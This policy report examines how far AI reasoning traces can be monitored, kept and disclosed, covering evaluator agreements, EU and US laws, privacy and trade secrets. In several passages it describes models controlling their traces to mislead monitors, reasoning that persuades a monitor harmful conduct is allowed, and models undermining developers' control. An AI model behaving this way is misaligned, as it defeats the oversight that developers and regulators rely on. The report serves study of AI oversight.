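The companies also test how well a model can control what it writes in its trace. A model would probably need this ability to mislead anyone with its trace, though it won't necessarily use it that way. OpenAI's Astra has much more of this ability than the company's earlier models. Anthropic found only a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1 over Mythos Preview, and only with the instructions that worked best. Google found no increase in Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for trace length. These results could mean that OpenAI's model has changed most, or that OpenAI's tests were better at getting models to show the ability.

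Some traces have become hard for people to read. In an October 2026 report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to excerpts from the agents' traces, presumably because readers would have struggled with the excerpts alone. Publishing both was the right choice, since a reader who doubts an interpretation can at least compare it with the original. If a law let developers submit only the interpretations, an inspector could not check them against the traces, just as someone given only a trace summary cannot.

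A readable trace may still mislead a monitor. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents as evidence that a monitor can fail to flag harmful conduct because the model's reasoning persuades it that the conduct is allowed. They therefore want developers to include such reasoning when testing uplift. An AI monitor reviewing the declined loan could make the same mistake if the agent had argued fluently that the income could only sensibly be read as annual.

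### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have seen far more than customers have. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces.

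In October, Anthropic made a longer-term arrangement that gave a team from METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove sensitive information. The team can probably read raw traces, since Anthropic shared them in the pilot.

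Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower, and each of the four organisations covers its own subject.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. One of the project's four questions is whether reasoning about doing so would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but not findings that are merely unfavourable, according to an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can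 establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It will get versions of the model from different points in the run, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. An inspector checking whether training had shaped the traces would need much the same records, but OpenAI has asked METR to look for misbehaviour in general.

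Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most explicit about traces. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to raw traces from a handful of models and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access during the project and will publish any requests OpenAI refuses.

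The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the model as it trains. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

| Evaluator | Raw traces included? | What it may publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Probably | Its findings, with no company veto | Removal of sensitive information |
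| METR at OpenAI | Probably, in the training records | Its findings | Removal of confidential information; requests for delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Probably | Two reports | As above, and whether to confirm what employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes | Findings about released models only | As above, and any further access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not public | Some findings as the work goes on | Not public in detail |

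OpenAI had signalled in September that it wanted delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that a model's traces have become unreliable, because the model's customers would want to know at once.

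A more serious restriction in Transluce's agreement bars its staff from publishing anything they learn about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though they will test at least one. If Transluce found an unreleased model behaving like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

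In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale criticises the OpenAI programme because only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

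Evaluators learn more about an AI developer under these agreements than the SEC learns about a trader's reasoning from most broker inspections. But OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material, whereas a broker can't choose which examiners the SEC sends or refuse a request for another file.

### What redaction can hide

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first big report under Anthropic's arrangement, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic did not veto anything, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had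 been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

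The public sentence left out the doubt, though it was not false. The omission mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether its models have reached an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. People who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

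A developer that publishes excerpts from reasoning traces can choose which steps readers see. Twenty steps quoted accurately from a long trace could still give a misleading picture of the rest. An evaluator who has read the whole trace can warn readers if the agreement with the developer allows it. The right to describe what is missing is therefore worth including in any disclosure duty that permits redaction.

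### When the developer chooses the test

Voluntary disclosure also depends on which tests a developer decides to run. Davies and Bearman do not specify any, so that developers can adopt better methods as they appear and have no single benchmark to train towards. But a developer could also drop a test on which its new model had done badly and use an easier one instead.

OpenAI's disclosure about Astra was informative largely because the company repeated its December 2025 tests, which let readers see that monitorability had fallen since the previous model. A rule could preserve such comparisons by letting developers introduce new tests while requiring them to keep reporting the old ones for the next few models.

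Outsiders can run some of these tests. In April 2026 Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's suite, along with code for calculating the scores. But running the tests the same way requires raw traces, so the public can check open-weight models much more easily than the closed models that lead the field.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that its members develop and publish monitorability tests as an industry norm. Standard tests would make companies easier to compare, but a good score could still be hard to interpret. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies rarely make claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to pass.

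Davies and Bearman hope that publishing indicators will make it embarrassing for a company to let its traces deteriorate. The one clear case so far gives that hope limited support. OpenAI's figures for Astra drew criticism in the press and questions from Senator Chris Van Hollen, but the company released the model anyway. OpenAI had also measured and reported the decline itself. A rival whose traces had deteriorated just as much would have escaped criticism if it had never run a comparable test, and OpenAI could avoid further criticism by leaving the comparison out of its next system card.

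## What AI laws require and what has been proposed

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States would clearly require OpenAI to include that comparison. Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs of certain AI systems. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. None of these laws mentions reasoning traces, though a voluntary EU code does.

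### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that qualify, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. A lender that used the earlier example's agent in the EU would therefore have to follow three articles on logs.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and supervise its daily operation. Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (activemind.legal,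 *Article 19*). Deployers have the same six-month minimum (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Six months is short for lending, about a quarter of the time that Regulation B requires US lenders to keep records of consumer applications. But Articles 19 and 26 require financial institutions that already follow EU rules on internal governance to keep the logs as part of their documentation under financial law, so a bank may have to keep them for much longer. A lender not covered by those governance rules only has to meet the six-month minimum.

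Regulators can see the logs too. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites Article 21, which requires a provider to give an authority access to logs under the provider's control on a "reasoned request". This is slightly stricter than the US rules for brokers, which let inspectors ask without giving a reason.

These duties were due to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment left the wording of the three articles unchanged, but it added a transitional rule under which a system already in use on the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore install its agent in November 2027 and avoid the logging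 duty until it significantly changed the design. Switching to a new model might count as a significant change, and lenders switch models often, so the exemption may not last long.

### Whether a reasoning trace is a log

Article 12 refers to "events", which the Act never defines. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* found that the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems do not contain the words "agent" or "reasoning". Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for other uses such as lending. Biometric identification logs must record the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

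The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks. A lawyer for the rejected applicant could argue that this includes the agent's reasoning, because an agent that guesses whether an income is monthly or annual is creating a risk. The lender probably has the stronger argument, which is that an event is something that happened, such as a query or a refusal, and that legislators who wanted the agent's working notes could have listed them. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) observes that the Act does not even specify a session log for agents, which would record less than a full trace.

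Technical standards may settle the question in practice, because companies that follow an approved European standard can presume they comply with the part of the Act it covers. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) noted in June that neither of the two logging standards was final. A summary of the drafts by the German engineering association VDE, *EU AI Act* (2025), lists time stamps, component identifiers, error messages and the steps a system took to recover from a failure, but not reasoning traces. The drafts impose no fixed format, so a company could add them.

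The applicant's lawyer has a better argument under Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless for oversight. A loan officer who sees only the application and the word "declined" cannot tell that the agent guessed. A trace is one way to fix that, but the lender could instead program the agent to flag uncertain figures.

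*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of Article 12. Its "interaction traces" are meant to capture failures between people and the system, such as confusion over who was responsible for a check. A rule based on this argument might require a record that the loan officer approved the refusal, but no record of why the agent proposed it.

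The current wording may even discourage lenders from logging traces, because a lender that includes them in its automatic log probably has to keep them for six months and show them to an authority on request. It can avoid both duties by never logging them.

The Act's logging duties are also hard to apply to the company that holds the raw trace. A lender that builds an agent on another company's model may be both the provider and the deployer, but the logging duties for both roles cover only logs under the lender's control. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and the 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. The lender could use such an agreement to demand raw traces only if it needed them to comply, which again depends on whether they count as logs.

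The amendment gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a more direct power to order a company to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Its officials can also enter premises and copy records. "Data" is broad enough to include reasoning traces. The power mainly applies to systems whose maker also built the underlying model, so it might cover a lending agent that OpenAI sold ready-made but probably not one that a lender built on OpenAI's model. An order also cannot recover traces that the company has already deleted.

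### The code that does mention traces

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including chains of thought where available. They also agree to provide versions with the fewest safeguards. Their reports to the AI Office must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The code separately mentions transparency into chains of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure.

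This is the closest European rules come to requiring disclosure of reasoning traces. It is useful, but it would not help the rejected applicant. Evaluators use the access to study large-scale risks and generate fresh traces by running the model themselves, so they don't need the developer to have kept the trace from a particular loan decision. The access also covers only released models, so it would not have included the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking about AI agents as "only preliminary at this stage", so the position may change.

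### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

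Under SB 53, one kind of critical incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The best evidence of such an incident would often be in the trace, but the law does not require developers to keep traces. Its one relevant retention rule requires a developer that redacts its published documents to keep the unredacted information for five years.

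New York's legislature came closer to requiring developers to keep traces. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Developers might well have stored traces with the records. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

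Both states' laws address catastrophes, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A wrongly declined loan falls far outside that definition, no matter how many applicants the same error affects.

### Proposals for keeping more

Guidance from an AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that companies building agents log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the guidance, the traces should show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decision. This proposal covers the lending agent's guess most directly, because such a log would preserve a line like "The income figure could be monthly."

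The contributors recommend this because an agent takes long chains of actions, and an investigator who sees only the last action cannot reconstruct the decision. They also want logs that reveal tampering. But they address the recommendation to the company that builds the agent, which may be a lender whose model supplier returns only a summary of the model's reasoning. The guidance is voluntary, and the contributors acknowledge research showing that traces can be unfaithful.

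An agent may also consist of several models that pass work to one another, in which case no single trace contains the whole decision. Guda and colleagues found that none of the agent software they used in their identity-checking system could produce a record of each decision good enough to support a refusal letter. Recording each model's inputs and outputs was not enough, so they had to log the messages between the agents. A retention duty that covered only "the model's trace" could leave out the point where one agent passed on an income figure but dropped the warning attached to it.

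*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a different kind of record, a tamper-evident history of a system from the choice of model through training and testing to daily use, including who approved each step. In the paper's invented example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. Investigators need to know which version was live, what instructions and settings it had, and whether anyone had approved an emergency change. These details are often scattered across software tools and emails.

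This audit trail would not contain the lending agent's guess, but it would give the inspector much of what is needed to rerun the application on the right version. It would also record the reward models and human ratings used to adapt a model, which the Singapore guidance on logging agents doesn't include. The trail would be difficult to maintain because several companies would have to keep compatible histories, and the model's developer has the least reason to share its part.

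### Deciding who may look

A law requiring developers to disclose reasoning traces could set different levels of access. A person refused credit would get the specific reasons for the refusal, as now. A financial regulator could request the trace from that decision, and approved auditors could examine large samples of traces, together with the training records, at the developer's offices. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar for social media by letting researchers vetted by regulators obtain platform data that the public cannot see.

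Tiers would let an inspector find the guess about income without making the model's reasoning trace public, which gives the developer less reason to clean up the trace. The developer would still have some reason to do so, because an applicant who sued could ask a court to order the trace's disclosure, and a regulator might quote it in a public penalty notice. Tiers would therefore work best alongside a rule against basing a penalty on a trace's wording alone.

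### Publishing measures

Under other proposals, developers would publish how readable and informative their traces are in general, but not the individual traces. Examples include the indicators presented at ICML in 2026 and the Frontier Model Forum's norm on standard tests.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further. Developers would regularly report how much reasoning their designs allow a model to do without writing anything, using serial depth, described at the start of this report, or an equivalent measure. They would also share evidence on how monitorability changes with design and training method. Outside experts would check the evidence, run their own experiments and report to the public, perhaps every six months.

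The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes. This would close the gap in the EU code, which covers only released models. Verifiers would not have to see the secret design. Redwood thinks interviewing staff could be enough, provided employees could also report false statements to the verifiers.

Redwood accepts that developers would have to reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest justifies it. A harder problem is that depth is a proxy that captures silent reasoning inside one model better than silent communication between several, such as through a shared memory that stores the models' internal numbers instead of words. Redwood therefore wants developers to describe such channels separately. It also suggests comparing how fast models are improving at solving problems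 without written reasoning to how fast their general ability is improving.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) in the US House of Representatives shares its title with a bill that Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in December 2023. The 2023 bill would have had the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers publish about their models, including the sources of training data and the models' known limitations. Its sponsors mainly wanted to help copyright owners and people harmed by biased or inaccurate answers. No leading model produced long reasoning traces then, and the bill did not mention them. General facts about training data might show why a lending model was likely to be biased, but they would not show why it turned down a particular applicant.

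Published measures can help a lender spot problems before it buys a model, but they don't help an inspector investigate a decision that has already gone wrong. Developers also have an incentive to improve their scores in whatever way is easiest.

### Preserving readable reasoning

All these measures assume that models will keep writing readable reasoning traces. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, starts from the possibility that they won't. A model designed to reason without words might perform as well for less money. Every developer might prefer all models to keep writing readable traces, but none wants to be the only one paying for it.

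Delaney and colleagues call the cost of keeping reasoning traces monitorable the "monitorability tax", and the policy they favor depends on its size. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement between companies may hold. If it is larger, a government could require sufficiently advanced models to have monitorable traces, or refuse to buy models that don't. If developers could avoid these measures by moving abroad, only an international agreement would work. Whatever the size of the tax, they recommend that governments start building ways to verify compliance now.

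Nobody knows how much efficiency AI developers would lose by keeping reasoning readable. One of the three authors asked a small, informal group of technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient wordless reasoning would be by the time AI matched human abilities in general. The median answer was ten times, but the researchers disagreed enormously. The same author guessed that readable reasoning would probably lose out if wordless reasoning were more than about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, voluntary agreements to keep reasoning readable will fail.

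The Frontier Model Forum's other norms are an attempt at such an agreement. Under these norms, developers should prefer not to train traces to "look nice", should prefer designs that need written reasoning until other methods of inspecting models are as informative, and should take monitorability scores into account when making technical choices. For example, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its traces much less legible.

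The norms on training and design begin with "all else equal", which is rarely the case. A developer that finds a cheaper or more capable design can truthfully say that the condition doesn't hold. The Forum also allows for one exception to its norm on training. Process supervision, which grades a model's individual steps to make its reasoning safer, may require training on the trace, and the Forum accepts that this could turn out to be the right choice.

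Redwood proposes that each developer publish a policy on which designs it considers dangerous to monitorability, what evidence it would need before using them, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. This would make the trade-offs visible without forbidding them. A published policy is easier to enforce than an industry norm, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does.

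### The declined loan under each proposal

| Proposal | What it would oblige | What the loan inspector would get | Protection against clean-looking traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Keeping event logs | Inputs, tool calls and the refusal | Little needed, as traces are probably not covered |
| Singapore guidance | Keeping logs with traces | The guess, if the lender receives raw traces | Tamper-evident storage only |
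| Ojewale and colleagues | Keeping a history of versions, training and approvals | The means to rerun the application | Records of training |
| Tiered access | Showing traces to selected readers | The guess, if someone kept it | Fewer readers; training records for auditors |
| Redwood Research | Publishing verified measures and a policy | Nothing about this loan | Outside experiments, and reports from staff |
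| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary tests, training norms and design norms | Nothing about this loan | A norm against cosmetic training, without checks |
| Delaney and colleagues | Preserving designs that write readable traces | Nothing directly, but the model would still write a trace | Verification of whatever rule governments adopt |

Incentive theory suggested four conditions for honest records: penalising harm rather than wording, inspecting the training, making deletion worse for the developer than keeping a damaging trace, and rewarding developers that admit mistakes. No proposal in the table meets all four. The two that would preserve or reveal the guess about income are the least specific about penalties, and the best provisions for checking training are in proposals that would not show the inspector any trace from the loan case.

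The conditions on deletion and self-reporting have received the least attention. Tamper-evident storage reveals a missing file only if someone checks, and none of the proposals focuses on leniency for companies that report their own faults. Yet outsiders know that OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally graded traces because the companies disclosed it. A law that combined the Singapore logs with the training history from Ojewale and colleagues would cover the right records, but its drafters would still have to decide how to treat a company that admits a fault in them.

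### Models that reason without text

If a duty applies only to readable traces, a developer can avoid it by using a model that reasons silently. The developer would then have no written reasoning to store, show and perhaps defend in court. In the invented example from the theory section, damaging traces exposed the developer to an expected cost of $2 million a year. It risked a fine if auditors noticed it shaping the traces, but it could legally replace them with silent reasoning.

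Developers are also interested in silent reasoning because it could let a model carry much more of its work from one step to the next. When a model writes a token, it picks one item from a vocabulary of perhaps 130,000, which conveys at most about 17 bits of information. The internal state behind that choice might consist of 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits. A model that reasons silently could feed this state directly back to its first layer instead of reducing it to a token. Not all of those bits are useful, and models that reason this way are harder to train.

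The engineering gain from a silent design, one without readable reasoning, would probably matter more to a developer than the law. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on computing for its reasoning models. A silent design that did the same work for a tenth of the price would save $450 million, and avoiding $2 million of legal exposure would hardly affect the decision. If the design saved only 0.2%, or $1 million, the legal exposure would be the larger reason to switch. The loophole therefore matters most when the two designs are close in cost, which is also when a modest rule in favour of readable reasoning could succeed.

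One reply is to apply the duty to the decision instead of the reasoning text. The AI Act's logging articles already work this way, since they apply to a high-risk system whether or not it writes any reasoning. A lender would have to keep the inputs, the event log and access to the same model version in every case. An inspector could then resubmit the declined application twice, once with the income marked as annual and once as monthly, and see whether the answer changed. This would expose the guess even if the model wrote no reasoning, but only if the inspector already suspected the income figure.

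Legislators could go further and require developers to show that a model that doesn't write out its reasoning is as easy to inspect as one that does. The Frontier Model Forum's design norm follows the same logic. The Forum judged in January 2026 that methods for reading a model's internal state did not yet meet that standard, so a strict version of this rule would for now amount to a ban on models that don't write out their reasoning. The rule would also need careful limits so that it didn't cover simpler systems, such as the statistical scorecards lenders have used for decades. Scorecards write out no reasoning, but anyone with the table of points can see how many a late payment deducts, and language models have no such table.

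A narrower rule would require readable reasoning only for high-stakes tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. Government purchasing would be a natural place to start, because an agency can refuse to buy a model without banning it for everyone else. The rule would be a poor fit for consumer lending, since current models can probably decide on a loan without writing out any reasoning.

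The co-author who collected the efficiency estimates worried that preserving readable reasoning could backfire. If developers agreed to avoid silent designs and the agreement collapsed several years later, they would all apply their increased computing power to those designs at once, and capabilities could jump dangerously fast. The author was undecided but thought readable reasoning was worth trying to preserve, partly because researchers could use the extra years to study models with readable reasoning and learn how to inspect those without it. Redwood's reports on prototypes would reduce the danger somewhat, because outsiders would have some idea of how much silent designs had improved before anyone released one.

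## Costs, privacy and trade secrets

Even if every reasoning trace were accurate and readable, keeping traces would cost money, and some readers could use them to do harm. Storage is the smallest expense, and the more serious objections are that traces expose users' private lives and help rivals copy a model.

### What it costs to keep and read traces

Suppose a developer handles one billion requests a day and its model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each. At four bytes a token, the archive grows by 8 terabytes a day, or about 2,900 terabytes a year. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, the bill reaches about $58,000 a month by the end of the first year. If the developer had to keep each trace for five years, the archive would level off at 14,600 terabytes and cost about $3.5 million a year to store.

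Agents on long jobs write far more than 2,000 tokens, but storing a trace still costs little compared with generating it. If a developer spends $1 to generate a million tokens, storing them for five years adds about half a cent.

Storing 20 million traces of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $3 a month. A person needs about six minutes to read one, so reading them all would take two million hours and cost $100 million at $50 an hour. An AI model priced at $1 per million tokens could screen them for private details for about $40,000. But screening everything the developer's model generates would cost $2 million a day, so it makes sense to redact only the traces that somebody asks to see.

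An archive also needs an index, security staff and lawyers to answer demands for access. Published figures for these costs are scarce. The CAT's $135 million cloud bill covered processing as well as storage, but the CAT holds trading data, which computers can sort much more easily than prose. Ojewale and colleagues found that their audit software added only modest overhead, but it records events and approvals and doesn't review the text of traces.

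### What a trace reveals about the user

A trace repeats what the user told the model and may include conclusions the user never stated. In the loan example, the applicant's bank statements might show monthly payments to a clinic. The event log would record the payments, but the trace might also contain "Possible chronic illness, so future income is uncertain." If that guess is wrong, the applicant can't correct it without knowing about it.

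*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models working as personal assistants frequently included sensitive user data in their traces. When the models reasoned for longer, they became more cautious in their answers but disclosed more in their traces.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether agents would combine scattered facts into a sensitive conclusion about someone. Across four models, turning reasoning on reduced the share of answers that leaked such a conclusion from 89.4% to 81.4%. But some traces contained the conclusion even when the answer left it out.

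Disclosing a summary instead of the full trace doesn't reliably protect information that a user wanted to keep private. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers to people who weren't entitled to it, but the summaries of its traces often did. A summary can also leave out evidence that an inspector needs.

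### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A court in a copyright case has already made one AI developer, OpenAI, keep its users' conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers and authors brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the chatbot used their work. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it.

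On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, explains that the order covered even logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a legal right to have erased. OpenAI unsuccessfully asked Wang to reconsider, then appealed. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) calls the demand an overreach that "fundamentally conflicts" with the company's privacy commitments.

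The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and many businesses that built on OpenAI's models. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, and it had no effect on businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI stored nothing for them.

In October 2025 the court approved a compromise that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from specified accounts. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

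The parties also fought over which chat logs the publishers could see. OpenAI offered to search its logs and hand over the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang instead ordered it to produce 20 million logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected the argument that it would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company began filtering out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

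In July, the publishers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI. A lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The publishers alleged that OpenAI had deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also alleged that it had made the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, 2026).

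OpenAI has since used the 20 million conversations in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October brief in which OpenAI said its expert had found only 24 verbatim copies in the sample. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use, and the question was still undecided in November.

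Like the Apple Card records, these logs may help the company they were meant to expose. The dispute also shows why a regulator shouldn't let a developer choose which traces to produce. If OpenAI had handed over only the results of its own search, the publishers would have had to trust that search, and they now accuse OpenAI of misleading them about its search tools.

### Deletion rights and promises not to store

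A statute can settle some of these conflicts in advance. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data unless EU or member-state law requires the company to keep it. An American retention law would not qualify for this exception. A developer with European customers might therefore have to store those customers' traces separately or leave them out, as the October compromise did.

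Maatman and colleagues advise companies not to use privacy law as an excuse for deleting evidence. They expect courts to prefer that companies separate or anonymise the data.

Contracts that promise no storage are a bigger obstacle. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, blocked both models for customers who hadn't agreed to share their data.

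Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning of "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI didn't follow, and in August its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised customers that they could keep using its best models without letting OpenAI store their data.

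Anthropic changed course about two weeks later. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the change followed pushback from businesses. Under the replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period, but eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention until the new system is ready.

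A developer that insists on storage when its competitors don't may lose customers to them, which is a good argument for a law that binds them all. Many of the customers who objected to storage worked in regulated industries, and Anthropic consulted every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. These customers wanted monitoring but didn't want another company holding files that only certain people may see. A lender would probably find a retention duty easier to accept if it could hold the records itself.

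### How traces help rivals

If the lender holds the raw traces, however, the developer has to hand them over. The developer's main fear is distillation, or training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. A trace gives the weaker model every step to imitate, not only the result. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) notes that training on traces works substantially better than training on answers alone.

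OpenAI named "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the traces of its o1 model in 2024 (OpenAI, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). It also wanted to monitor traces it had not trained to look acceptable, and it didn't want to show users whatever those traces contained.

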